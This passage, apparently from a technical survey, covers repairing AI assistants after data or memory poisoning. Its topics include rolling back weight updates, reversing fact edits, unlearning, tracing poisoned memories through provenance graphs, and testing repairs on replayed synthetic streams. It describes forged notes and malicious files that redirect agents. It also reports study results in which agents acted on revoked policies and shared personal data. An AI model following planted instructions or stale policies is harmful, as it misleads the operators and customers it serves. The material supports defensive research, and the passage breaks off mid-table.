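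An eight-billion-parameter model received six updates in sequence. After each update, in both runs, all 6.9 billion weights covered by the method still rounded to their published codes. In a smaller model given six updates without a break, one weight in 1.4 billion left its rounding interval.

Each update uses up some of the room inside the intervals, so the operator eventually has to *consolidate*, which means rounding the changed weights into a new base file. In Liu and colleagues' runs, this changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes. Subtracting a later update then restores only the new file, which already contains whatever the model learned from earlier updates. Operators should therefore keep the old base file and allow time for delayed faults to appear before consolidating. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that recovering the released file doesn't make its safety tests valid for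 the updated model.

### Fact edits inside and outside the weights

For a table of weights $W$, a column $u$ and a row $v^\top$, a rank-one edit such as ROME is

$$W' = W + uv^\top.$$

The retailer can restore the old table if it kept a copy. If it kept only $u$ and $v$, it can subtract their product, but this recovers the old table only if nothing else has changed the table since. Each later edit started from the weights left by earlier ones, so removing an edit from the middle of a sequence has the same problem as subtracting an ordinary update.

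Other methods keep edits in a side memory and leave the original weights alone, so deleting the side memory restores the original behaviour. GRACE stores corrections as separate entries. WISE copies one of the model's weight matrices and edits the copy. For each query, the model compares the outputs of the two matrices and uses the copy only if they differ enough. If many edits share one copy, though, removing a single edit requires retraining the copy without it.

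Side memories have their own weaknesses. In tests reported in *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GRACE was accurate but often failed to apply a correction when the question was reworded, while WISE protected unrelated answers but lost some of its edits. Zhang and colleagues still recommend using external memory first and editing the weights only in small steps.

REPAIR is a system for long sequences of edits that works somewhat like SISA. It spreads edits over several side memories, deletes the one in which the largest share of edits has failed, and trains a replacement on the samples with errors. However, it counts an edit as failed only if the model doesn't give the answer the editor wanted, so a forged edit that works would stay. REPAIR also merges side memories into shared weights, and deleting a side memory after the merge doesn't remove its edits.

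### Reversing an edit without the original weights

Sometimes no original exists to go back to, for example because the operator downloaded a model that someone else had already edited. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to recover the old answers from the edited weights alone. Any table of weights can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

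$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

A ROME edit is a rank-one change to a weight matrix, and it has to be strong to override the original fact. Youssef and colleagues therefore expected it to be among the largest rank-one components of the edited matrix, and they rebuilt the matrix without the $k$ largest. In the older GPT2-XL, the largest component was nearly identical to the edit, while in Llama 3 the edit was spread over several components.

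The table gives the best results for each model on 310 edits, tested one at a time.

| Model | Original answer restored | Edited answer still given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The method is better at removing an edit than at restoring the old fact. In one example, Llama 3 originally said that the singer Doug Paisley was a citizen of Canada. An edit changed the answer to Belgium, and the repair changed it to the United States. The percentages are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best $k$ for each model after seeing the results and compared only the next token, not whole answers. On six standard language tasks, the repaired Llama 3 did about as well as the edited one.

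The reversal method was mostly less effective on edits made with other techniques. It restored 55% of the original answers on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral 7B after MEMIT edits. Reversing edits made with AlphaEdit, a newer technique that spreads its changes more thinly, required dropping hundreds or thousands of pieces. This restored 81% of the original answers on GPT2-XL and 64% on Llama 3.

The same idea can help detect an edit. Youssef and colleagues gave the models 100 ordinary passages to continue while varying $k$ from 0 to 15. An unedited GPT-J produced 1.37 different continuations per passage on average, compared with 2.46 for an edited one. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.36 and 1.84. They also trained models to predict the new answer from the edited weights. These models succeeded for 91% to 99% of ROME edits on familiar types of fact, but for less than 3% of AlphaEdit edits.

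Dropping the largest pieces doesn't distinguish between good and bad edits. If the retailer had edited 60 product facts and one edit was wrong, the procedure could also undo many of the correct ones. An operator with its own snapshots and edit log has little reason to use this procedure.

### Approximate unlearning

When there is no suitable snapshot and replay would take too long, the operator can train the model further to remove the unwanted effect. Retraining from the beginning would remove it exactly, but most companies lack the resources to do so. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) cites about 1.7 million GPU-hours for training Llama 2 70B, equivalent to 71 days on 1,000 GPUs.

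*Gradient ascent* adjusts the weights to make the bad examples less likely, the reverse of ordinary training. In the one-weight example, θ is 3.5 and the bad target is 10. If each step moves θ away from the target by half the distance between them, the first step gives 0.25, which is fairly close to the right answer of 1, but the second gives −4.625. The procedure has no rule for when to stop, and X notes that gradient ascent can destabilize a model.

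*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) lists several alternatives. Negative preference optimization adapts a method for training models on people's preferences, treating the unwanted replies as the rejected ones. It is meant to remove more of the unwanted knowledge while doing less damage to the rest of the model. Other methods look for the parts of the network that hold the unwanted knowledge and change only those.

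The retailer could collect the conversations in which the assistant wrongly refunded a travel kettle and train the adapter to avoid those replies. Wrong refunds might then drop only because the assistant refuses every refund for a kettle, so the tests need to include customers who returned the kettle and are owed a refund. They also need to include unrelated requests, to reveal side effects. Unlearning is a new update to the weights, so it should go through quarantine like any other.

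Good test results don't prove that the bad data has stopped influencing the model. X cites work by Du and colleagues (2025) in which models that had apparently unlearned some text still leaked private information about it. Yoon and colleagues (2026), whom X also cites, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the removal of specified data and use other names for suppressing an answer or teaching a refusal. The section on later updates covers whether such repairs survive further training.

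### A rehearsal buffer that teaches the fault again

Rehearsal can reintroduce the bad examples after any of these repairs. Atreja and colleagues take 10% to 20% of each new training set from the data that trained the previous model. If the retailer does the same and repairs the weights without removing the bad examples from its buffer of old conversations, the next few nights of training may teach the assistant the false rule again.

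In the one-weight example, the retailer has restored θ to 0, and all new data has the good target of 2. If a fifth of each training set comes from a buffer that holds only the bad example, the combined target is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3.6$.

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean buffer | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Bad buffer | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.15 | 3.6 |

More good updates don't solve the problem, because each one also trains on the bad example in the buffer. If only a tenth of the buffer is bad and the rest agrees with the new data, θ eventually reaches 2.16. The effect is smaller, but it lasts until someone removes the bad data from the buffer.

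Random sampling can delay the fault's return. The retailer might draw 400 conversations a night from a buffer of 20,000 that includes 20 in which the model applied the forged rule. Each of those 20 has a 2% chance of being drawn on a given night. The chance that at least one is drawn within a week is $1-0.98^{140}$, or about 94%. But the chance that none is drawn on the first night is 67% ($0.98^{20}$), so a test the next morning could easily suggest that the repair had held.

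Rehearsal is good at preserving what a model has learned, which makes bad examples in the buffer more dangerous. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model kept only 19.3% of what it had learned in its first task after five later updates. Rehearsing a sample of earlier material raised that to 84.8%. Their material consisted of real facts, but the training procedure cannot distinguish true examples from false ones.

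Before training resumes, the retailer should therefore search the buffer for the forged note and for conversations that applied it. Loading the buffer saved with an old snapshot doesn't guarantee a clean one, because a snapshot from after day 10 may include the same examples.

### Two costs of old snapshots

Loading an old snapshot brings back every fault that the operator has fixed since it was saved. In the earlier example of refunds to a different card, the update on day 8 let strangers collect refunds on small orders. If the retailer restored the identity check on day 40 and then loaded $A_{10}$ to remove the kettle rule, strangers could collect those refunds again. Before loading a snapshot, the retailer should list the corrections made since it was saved. It should then reapply the urgent ones before the assistant goes live. The probes written for each correction can show which corrections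 are missing.

Old snapshots may also hold data that the operator had to erase. The European Union's data-protection law gives people the right to have their personal data deleted in some circumstances, and a model can memorize parts of its training data. If a customer wrote to the assistant on day 5 and the retailer erased her data on day 40, the snapshots from $A_6$ to $A_{40}$ may still contain it, and loading $A_{10}$ would put that data back into use.

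Deleting those 35 snapshots would make later repairs harder. The last usable snapshot before the kettle fault would be $A_5$, so a replay would have to repeat 59 updates instead of 54. Bisection could show only that the fault entered between $A_5$ and $A_{41}$. The retailer could instead lock the snapshots away and remove the customer's data again whenever it loads one. Whether that is enough is a legal question.

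A replay log raises the same problem on a smaller scale. X's system deletes the text of a removed example from the data it replays, but the log keeps the example's identifier, which is personal data if it is a customer's name or email address. X suggests replacing such identifiers with coded ones and warns that copies of the text may survive in backups, caches and old checkpoints.

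## Reverting memories, summaries and skills

Repairing the adapter doesn't change the text the assistant reads. The forged rule about travel kettles is still in the original note, the summary of supplier terms and the refund skill, and the retailer has to remove it from all three.

### What survives a deletion

A memory system routinely makes copies of the information it stores. It summarises old conversations and indexes each entry with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the entry's meaning and helps the system find it. It may also cache finished answers for reuse. Deleting the original record removes none of these copies unless the system is designed to track them.

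Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured what a deletion leaves behind. They planted random codes in chat histories, let an agent store and summarise the conversations, and then had the memory system forget the codes. To get the codes back, they asked for them directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and imitated a developer's debugging command. The *Forgetting Residue Score* is the share of codes that the agent still reveals:

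$$FRS_t = \frac{\text{codes recovered from tier } t \text{ after the deletion}}{\text{codes planted}}.$$

The tier $t$ is either the original records or the summaries made from them. The table gives the worse of the two scores for a system that summarised the key facts.

| What the system cleaned | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Original records only | 21% | 22% |
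| Original records and summaries | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the originals was no better than deleting nothing. Three ways of cleaning the summaries worked: rewriting them from cleaned text, removing the code and dropping any entry this left empty, and replacing the code with a redaction mark. The deletion test used only 50 conversations, so even with a score of zero, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 6%.

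The 20% figure probably understates the retailer's problem. Summaries usually left out the random codes, so Gemma revealed only 21% of them before any deletion, compared with 79% when the system stored full conversations. But a summary of supplier terms is supposed to include a refund rule. The test also counted only exact copies of a code, so it would miss a reworded rule, and it didn't check for traces in embeddings or caches.

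Existing memory products do little to withdraw copies derived from an invalid source. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in *MEMOREPAIR* after a source became invalid because it was deleted or corrected, or because a tool changed. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed available to the agent, and at least 92.4% of the agent's later actions used invalid information. None of the six products has a function for withdrawing everything derived from a source.

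### The kettle rule as a provenance graph

To find the copies, the retailer needs a provenance record that lists what each item was made from. It can draw this record as a graph, with an arrow from each source to everything derived from it. The forged rule spread along this path:

$$\text{forged note} \rightarrow \text{supplier summary} \rightarrow \text{refund skill} \rightarrow \text{cached answer and case note}$$

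Some of these items also had genuine sources, which determine what the retailer can rebuild.

| Item | Made from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Forged note | – | Revoke |
| Supplier's delivery terms | – | Keep |
| Returns policy | – | Keep |
| Supplier summary | Forged note, delivery terms | Rebuild from the delivery terms |
| Refund skill | Supplier summary, returns policy | Rebuild from the new summary and the policy |
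| Cached answer about travel kettles | Refund skill | Delete |
| Case note about a wrong refund | Refund skill, a customer's conversation | Move to the accounts, where the assistant can't read it |

The retailer first quarantines the note. It then follows the arrows to the note's four descendants, and quarantines and revokes those too. Next it rebuilds the summary and then the skill, because a skill rebuilt from the old summary would copy the rule again.

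The rebuilt summary and skill then go through quarantine, like any other update.

The case note needs different treatment because the refund did happen. The retailer should keep a record of the refund in its accounts, but the assistant could treat the note as a precedent.

Sometimes an item has no clean source left. If the forged rule led the assistant to skip its usual questions about a returned kettle, the answers aren't in the conversation, so a new case note can't include them. When the retailer can't separate the good material from the bad, it has to load a full snapshot from before the fault and replay the later updates it trusts.

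### Testing selective repair

Uyar's self-published paper *Selective Revocation and Replay* tested this procedure on an agent that reads local files. The program takes a list of suspect sources, revokes everything derived from them and repeats only the steps that wrote affected memories or summaries. If it can't clean the inputs to one of those steps, it does a full rollback instead.

Each test had four sessions. The agent read a malicious file in the first and gathered harmless information in the second. After the repair, the third session checked whether the attack still worked, and the fourth checked whether the agent remembered the harmless information. In the main set of tests, fixed rules replaced a language model. The table gives the results for an agent that stored its memories as separate entries.

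| Method | Attack still works | Score on harmless information | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Yes | 0 | 8 |
| Deleting the source, resetting everything, or revoking without rebuilding | No | 0 | 8 |
| Full rollback and replay | No | 0.75 | 17 |
| Selective repair | No | 0.75 | 9 |

The agent made eight calls even without any repair, presumably for the follow-up sessions. If so, selective repair added one call and the full rollback added nine.

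The saving disappeared when the agent kept a rolling summary, a single text that it repeatedly rewrote. The program then fell back to a full rollback every time and used all 17 calls. This is probably because each version of a rolling summary builds on the last, so every version after the malicious file may contain something from it. Repairs would therefore be easier for the retailer if the nightly tidying process wrote a separate summary for each supplier.

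Uyar also ran two of the cases three times each with a real language model, Qwen2.5 14B. The attack persisted in all six runs without a repair and in none of the six runs with a repair. In the travel case, a malicious file had told the agent to consult a restricted document about reimbursements. The program revoked four items and repeated two writing steps, after which the agent used the public travel policy again and still remembered a contractor's $45 daily meal allowance. Even if the six repaired runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 39%.

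The paper proves that the repaired memory doesn't depend on the revoked sources, provided that all influence between sessions passes through logged items, the log of sources is complete, the list of suspects includes every bad source, and repeating a step on the same input gives the same result. The retailer could meet the first condition only by treating the adapter separately, since the adapter also carries lessons from one day to the next.

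### Blocking access before rebuilding

Zhao and colleagues' system, MemoRepair, withdraws every affected item before rebuilding any. Skipping the withdrawal cut repair time by about half but left all the stale items in use until the repair finished. While items are withdrawn, the retailer's assistant can't handle some refund requests, so a person has to take over.

The system then decides which items are worth rebuilding. It gives each item $i$ a value $w_i$ and a repair cost $c_i$, sets $x_i$ to 1 if it will rebuild the item and 0 if not, and maximises

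$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i, \qquad \text{with } x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the cost matters. Suppose the retailer's refund skill has a value of 5 and a cost of 2, while the supplier summary has a value of 0.5 and a cost of 3. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the setting in the main tests, the skill scores 4.4 and the summary −0.4. The summary isn't worth rebuilding on its own, but the skill depends on it, and together they score 4.0.

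MemoRepair finds the optimal combination of items to rebuild. A simpler rule that ranked items by value relative to cost rebuilt fewer of them at a higher cost in all six comparisons. The next table gives the percentage of candidate items that MemoRepair rebuilt and put back into use.

| Test set | Source deleted | Source corrected | Tool changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench (tasks with tools) | 22.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |
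| MemoryArena (long series of tasks) | 5.1% | 33.1% | 17.0% |

These rates are more than 90% of those achieved by trying to rebuild everything, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But most items stayed out of use, especially after a deletion. Corrections did better because they supplied a replacement for the bad source, so the retailer should ask the real supplier for its terms before rebuilding.

No stale item remained available after the repair, but the design guarantees this as long as the provenance record is complete. Zhao and colleagues also report a task score, which they calculate by deducting points for missing and stale items, so it doesn't measure how well the agent did its tasks. MemoRepair scored 0.2 to 1.4 points higher, out of 100, than withdrawing everything.

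Checking only the format of rebuilt items had a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and checking only their performance on tasks had a rate of 29.8%. The full set of checks let no stale items through.

In another test, an adapter had learned from the invalid data. Cleaning up the memory store stopped the agent from using stale items, but the share of unwanted material the adapter suppressed rose only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Unlearning alone raised that share to 85.7%, but the agent still used stale information in 83.4% of its actions. Doing both raised the share to 86.4% and reduced stale use to zero.

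### Rolling back the whole memory

When selective repair is unsafe, the operator can restore the entire memory store to an earlier version. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a complete snapshot after every memory write. To test whether an agent could answer as if later memories had never existed, the researchers gave it a whole series of conversations, had the system restore an earlier version of its memory, and asked questions about the situation at that time.

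The table gives F1 scores on LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer from the earlier point | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Same instruction, with the full history in the prompt | 19.3% | 20.6% | 13.5% |
| Search for relevant memories, without a rollback | 28.9% | 27.1% | 19.4% |
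| ChronoMem | 36.1% | 38.5% | 31.3% |

ChronoMem also scored highest on a second benchmark, answering 44.6% to 55.1% of questions correctly, compared with 31.0% to 35.5% for searching without a rollback. Telling an agent to disregard everything since day 10 would therefore be a poor substitute for restoring the retailer's memory store. Still, all three models were small and even the best scores were low. The scores also measure whether answers were right, so they don't show how often an agent used later information that it should have disregarded.

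Users can ask ChronoMem in ordinary language to go back to an earlier version, but it often picks the wrong one. On LoCoMo, it chose the right version only 20.5% of the time. On the second benchmark, the preprint reports 33.4% in a table but 39.4% in the text. A wrong choice is risky because ChronoMem removes all versions after the one it restores.

The retailer can skip the search because bisection has already identified $A_{10}$ as the last good version, and ChronoMem accepts a version number. Restoring $A_{10}$ would also remove 54 nights of other memories, so the retailer should first copy the later versions and the conversation logs, then use them to rebuild the good memories.

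### Revoked records that agents still obey

Many memory systems keep an outdated fact and mark it as invalid, so that someone can later check which facts the system treated as current at a given time. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five such products stopped agents from acting on invalidated facts. In one scenario, an old policy allowed a company to send personal data to outside vendors and a new one prohibited it. The researchers put both policies in memory and asked nine models to decide what to do.

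Revocation failed in three ways:

- The system never recorded that the old policy was invalid. Cognee, langmem and mem0 failed like this in all nine scenarios when they had to work out the change from ordinary text.
- The system recorded the change but didn't tell the application. Zep returned the old policy without its status.
- The system recorded the change and made it visible, but still returned the old policy. Graphiti did this by default, and mem0 did it when the researchers switched off its normal filter.

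In the third group, the agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. The old policy came first in the search results every time, possibly because its wording was more absolute. The agents saw only the text of the two policies, so they couldn't tell which was current. With mem0's normal filter on, the agents took no unsafe actions in 810 trials.

Filtering out revoked records before the agent read them reduced unsafe actions to zero in both systems. Telling the models to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%. Checking the chosen action afterwards lowered it to 18.1%, even though Shen and colleagues gave the checker the text of the revoked policies.

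The filter stopped working reliably once agents saved their own decisions. In one test, agents acted on an old policy in Graphiti, and the researchers stored a record of each decision as a current fact. The filter hid the old policy from a new agent but left the record visible, and the agent acted unsafely in 71.6% of cases. Two tasks later, the rate was 83.1%. When Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way, it kept only 22 of 358 as current records, but 19 of those 22 led to an unsafe action on the next task with the filter on. The record of a decision is a descendant of the policy behind it, so the retailer has to withdraw the record too.

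A second agent is no safeguard if it reads the same memory as the first. When one agent had acted unsafely and saved its decision, a reviewer answering its own question also chose the unsafe action in 341 of 354 cases. Filtering every agent's memory reads reduced each agent's rate of unsafe actions to zero.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard for systems that don't mark revoked records. It looks for contradictory facts and withholds the older one, but on Zep it caught only 4 of 14 revoked records. An early version guessed which fact was newer from the order of the search results, and on a system without dates it raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. If the later version can't date the facts, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

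### Scoring a recovery

A repair can fail by leaving bad memories in place, by deleting too many good ones, or by letting the bad ones return. *Recovery-Completeness* combines all three in one number. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, describes the measure along with a shared format for storing and deleting agents' memories:

$$RC = \text{HarmonicMean}(ER, UR) \times RR = \frac{2 \cdot ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \times RR.$$

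$ER$ measures how much of the poison the repair eradicated, $UR$ how much useful memory it kept, and $RR$ how well the repaired store resists the poison's return. Each runs from 0 to 1. If $ER = 0.9$, $UR = 0.8$ and $RR = 0.75$, the harmonic mean of $ER$ and $UR$ is $1.44/1.7 \approx 0.847$, and multiplying it by $RR$ gives an overall score of about 0.64. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero, because the first makes $ER$ zero and the second makes $UR$ zero.

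Very different repairs can get the same score. A repair with 0.64 for eradication, 0.64 for retained usefulness and 1 for resistance also scores 0.64 overall. It leaves more than a third of the poison in place, compared with a tenth in the first case, but none of what it removes comes back. The retailer should look at all three numbers, since any remaining copy of the kettle rule could cost it money.

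Munirathinam used the measure to compare seven repair procedures on a store with 30 poisoned entries of five types. The best procedure also happened to score 0.64. It used memorywire's source field to find and delete every entry from an untrusted source. A procedure that scanned the content with detectors from OWASP, a software-security organisation, scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. The detectors look for leaked secrets and typical attack wording, but the poison was plausible false statements. They would probably have missed the kettle note too.

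Deleting by source removed four of the five types, but not malicious instructions inside otherwise genuine memories from trusted sources. None of the procedures removed this type without also destroying useful memories, so memorywire's repair tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. If the five types were equally common, removing four would give an $ER$ of 0.8 and an $RC$ of at most 0.89. The actual $RC$ of 0.64 would then mean the procedure also lost useful memories or let some poison return.

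The same person created the repair tool, the benchmark and the measure, and the test set was small. The result also depends on accurate source labels. If the retailer had labelled the forged note as coming from a trusted supplier, deleting untrusted entries would have left it in place.

### Missing links and forged sources

If a few links are missing from the provenance record, a repair can miss many descendants. Zhao and colleagues removed links at random and counted the affected items still in use after a repair. Their results are close to what a chain of 19 links would give, where a search along the whole chain fails with probability $1-(1-p)^{19}$ if each link has a probability $p$ of being missing.

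| Links missing | Affected items still in use | Prediction for a 19-link chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

This shows how small losses add up, though it doesn't measure the depth of a real graph, which has branches. The software should therefore log an item's sources whenever it writes the item, because a model that has to list them afterwards may omit some.

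Recording too many possible sources for each summary makes selective repair less precise. If the retailer's tidying process reads 500 memories at once and writes 40 summaries, the log can show only that each summary may depend on any of the 500. One forged note would then make all 40 summaries suspect, and selective repair would be little better than a full rollback. Processing each supplier's memories separately would limit the suspect summaries to those for one supplier.

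The record can also be false. In memorywire, the source field is optional and comes with the request to store a memory, so an agent that mistook the forged note for company policy could label it as company policy. The retailer's software should set the label based on the channel the material came through and prevent the assistant from changing it. A summary of several sources should inherit the label of the least trusted one.

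An attacker with access to the log could remove the evidence. Munirathinam notes that memorywire's own code only adds entries to its log, but anyone who can write to the database file can change or delete them. A planned version will include a fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one to make later changes detectable. The fingerprints can't show that an entry was true when it was written.

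A correct record helps little if the deletion fails. Cognee doesn't return its internal ID when it stores a memory, so memorywire generates its own, and a request to delete the memory by that ID does nothing. After every deletion, the retailer should check that a search no longer finds the item.

### Copies outside the operator's reach

The retailer can revoke only what its own systems control. By day 64, an employee may have pasted the refund rule into a handbook, or the assistant may have sent the supplier summary to another company's agent. Neither Uyar nor Su and colleagues try to repair copies outside the agent's memory. If the retailer kept a log of what the assistant exported and to whom, it would at least know whom to ask for a correction.

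The false rule can also return from copies stored outside the assistant's memory. If the assistant reads the employee's handbook next month, it may save the rule as a new memory with a source that looks reliable. Restoring a backup made between day 10 and the repair would also bring the rule back. The retailer should keep a list of revoked claims, check new memories against it and apply it again after loading any backup. An exact text match would miss a reworded rule, so the check has to compare meanings and will sometimes block a legitimate update. The list should also be kept out of the assistant's searchable memory, because the assistant may follow a revoked rule it finds there.

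## Testing source removal on replayable synthetic streams

Suppose the retailer deletes the forged note, and the next day the assistant declines the refund request that exposed the fault. The repair may have worked, or the assistant may have declined that request by chance and might still approve the next one. To find out, the retailer would need to compare it with a second assistant that had served the same customers over the same weeks but never received the note. The retailer has no such assistant because it ran the live system only once, with the note included.

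Researchers can create both histories with a synthetic stream, which is a generated sequence of customers, documents and updates. They plant the harmful item themselves, so they know what it is and when it arrived, and they can replay the sequence as often as they like. Few studies have done this. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing descendants or on how repaired agents behave once they start learning again. Most of the studies they reviewed measure whether an attack succeeds or a defence blocks it, and those measurements can't show whether the defence repaired the cause or only stopped one event.

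### Four versions of the same stream

For the retailer's assistant, the stream could be 50 days of generated conversations, where the forged note arrives on day 10 and the repair happens on day 20. The researcher fixes the random seed, a number that makes a program repeat the same random choices, and runs the stream in four versions, or *arms*.

| Arm | Day 10 | Day 20 | Days 21 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
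| Never exposed | Harmless supplier note | No change | Keeps learning |
| Exposed | Forged note | No change | Keeps learning |
| Source deleted | Forged note | Delete the note | Keeps learning |
| Rolled back | Forged note | Restore $A_{10}$, replay the clean data | Keeps learning |

The researcher tests every arm just after the repair and several more times during resumed learning.

The never-exposed arm receives a harmless note because having one fewer record might by itself change the assistant's behavior. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, likewise gives its clean and poisoned histories the same number of records. In another of its comparisons, both histories contain the same records in a different order, which isolates the effect of path dependence.

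All four arms are identical until the note arrives, so the researcher can run the first nine days once, save a snapshot and start each arm from it. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) uses the same shortcut when an agent has to forget an item, and replays only the steps after the agent read it.

The researcher should check two things before drawing any conclusion about the repair. First, the exposed arm has to show the harm, because otherwise a good result after the deletion isn't evidence that the deletion worked. Second, two runs of the never-exposed arm with the same seed should give the same results. If they differ, something other than the note is changing the results.

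### Measuring what remains

*Residual influence* is the difference in behaviour between the repaired system and the one that was never exposed:

$$RI_t = B(A_t^{\text{repaired}}) - B(A_t^{\text{never}}).$$

Here $B$ could be the share of a fixed set of refund requests that the assistant wrongly grants. These invented results show why the researcher should measure $B$ more than once.

| Wrong refunds | Day 21 | Day 30 | Day 50 |
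|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Exposed | 60% | 62% | 65% |
| Source deleted | 15% | 40% | 58% |
| Rolled back | 2% | 2% | 12% |

After the deletion, residual influence rises from 13 percentage points to 38 and then 55. This could happen if the refund skill still contained the rule and the assistant kept learning from its own wrong refunds. After the rollback, residual influence is zero until at least day 30 but reaches 9 points by day 50, perhaps because the rehearsal buffer contained a few bad conversations. If the test had ended on day 21, the deletion would have looked fairly successful and the rollback perfect.

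Subtracting the never-exposed assistant's error rate keeps the researcher from blaming the note for mistakes the assistant makes without it. This matters for wrong refunds, which an assistant can easily grant without having read a forged note, but matters little for leaks of a random code, which an agent can hardly guess. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret, let it write a summary and then deleted the original record. A single direct question got the secret out of Qwen2.5 7B in about two thirds of cases, and in none of the matched runs that had never contained it. When the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that the provenance record linked to the deleted message, they recovered no secrets.

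Residual influence can also be negative, for instance if the repaired assistant refuses every kettle refund. The researcher therefore also needs to measure how the repaired assistant handles legitimate refund requests, and to count the individual requests on which the two assistants disagree.

Ordinary requests may not reveal all the information that remains after a deletion. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test called MemCut that tries to recover deleted information both through the agent's normal search and by giving the surviving items directly to a model. If only the second succeeds, the information is still in the store and could come back when the search method changes.

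Counterfactual removal of a single memory, as in *MemPoison* (2026), shows how much that memory affects one answer. It doesn't show what the agent would have written over the previous weeks if the memory had never existed, so it can't replace the never-exposed arm.

### Matching the random draws

Both arms have to get the same customers in the same order, or differences between customers will obscure the effect of the note. Setting the same seed at the start isn't enough. If the exposed assistant makes one extra random choice on day 10, it uses up a random number that the other arm will use for its next customer, and the two arms get different customers from then on.

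The simulator in *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem. It compares ways of revising an agent's skill without running a language model. A list of scores between 0 and 1 represents the agent's capabilities. Each proposed update raises the current capability by 0.075 to 0.145 and may raise or lower the ones the agent learned earlier. Every method starts with the same scores and faces the same random events. Each method's own random choices come from a separate sequence, so they can't change the events another method faces.

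The researchers ran 100 such worlds for each of 113 settings, 11,300 in all. A method that accepted every update finished with an average capability of 0.462, slightly below the 0.475 of an agent that never changed. The researchers' own method, which tests a few earlier capabilities and tries to repair any damage before accepting an update, reached 0.681. In the settings with interference between capabilities, it reduced forgetting by 56% relative to accepting every update. But it also gave up 0.029 of immediate improvement, more than the limit of 0.02 the researchers had set in advance.

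Liu and colleagues couldn't use matched draws in their experiments with a real model, GPT-5.4, because its provider doesn't let users fix the seed. They let the model revise a skill with up to one, two or five attempts at repair, and the final accuracy was 77.5%, 73.1% and 70.3% respectively. Each setting produced a separate history from the start, so they don't claim that the additional attempts caused the decline.

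The benefit of pairing follows from the variance of a difference:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

If $X$ and $Y$ are the wrong-refund rates of two arms with the same customers, an unusually difficult set of customers raises both, and the covariance term in $\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)$ removes that shared variation. Suppose differences between streams have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the model's own randomness, which the researcher can't control, has a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two arms then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(16+1)}$, or 5.8 points, if they are unpaired and $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4 points, if they are paired. To measure residual influence to within about one point, the researcher would need around 130 streams without pairing and about ten with it. Pairing is therefore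 worthwhile even if the model has no fixed seed.

The customers also have to react to what the assistant does. The simulator can give each customer a random number in advance. If a customer's number is 0.37, she complains whenever the assistant's reply has more than a 37% chance of drawing a complaint. She might complain in one arm and not in another, but only because the assistants treated her differently.

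### Why one stream is not enough

A repair that works in one stream can fail in another because the updates came in a different order. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own instructions, found that severe losses of ability were concentrated in a small number of histories. Average performance could improve while a few agents got much worse. If a repair fails in one stream in ten, a researcher who runs a single stream has a 90% chance of missing the failure. With 30 streams, the chance is about 4% ($0.9^{30}$).

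Asking more questions doesn't make up for testing too few streams. If the researcher puts 1,000 refund requests to an assistant trained on one stream, the answers measure that assistant precisely but give little evidence of how the repair would have worked on another stream. The researcher should calculate residual influence separately for each stream and report the worst results along with the average.

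The streams should also vary in the timing and order of events, as well as in their random numbers. The forged note could arrive early or late, before or after a genuine notice from the same supplier, and the repair could follow two or twenty days later. Liu and colleagues mainly used one fixed task order in the GPT-5.4 experiments, which they list as a limitation.

### Skills that outlive their source

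In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an operator deletes poisoned experience that an agent has already turned into a skill. Their dataset had 150 trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work), of which 65 contained harmful actions inside seemingly legitimate tasks, 65 were openly malicious versions, and 20 were clean. Two systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, converted the records into skills. The model DeepSeek-v4-flash did all the reasoning and also served as a judge of whether a skill was malicious.

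The deletion test used only SkillX and 25 tasks that were meant to call up the harmful skills.

| Condition | Tasks that triggered a violation |
|---|---|
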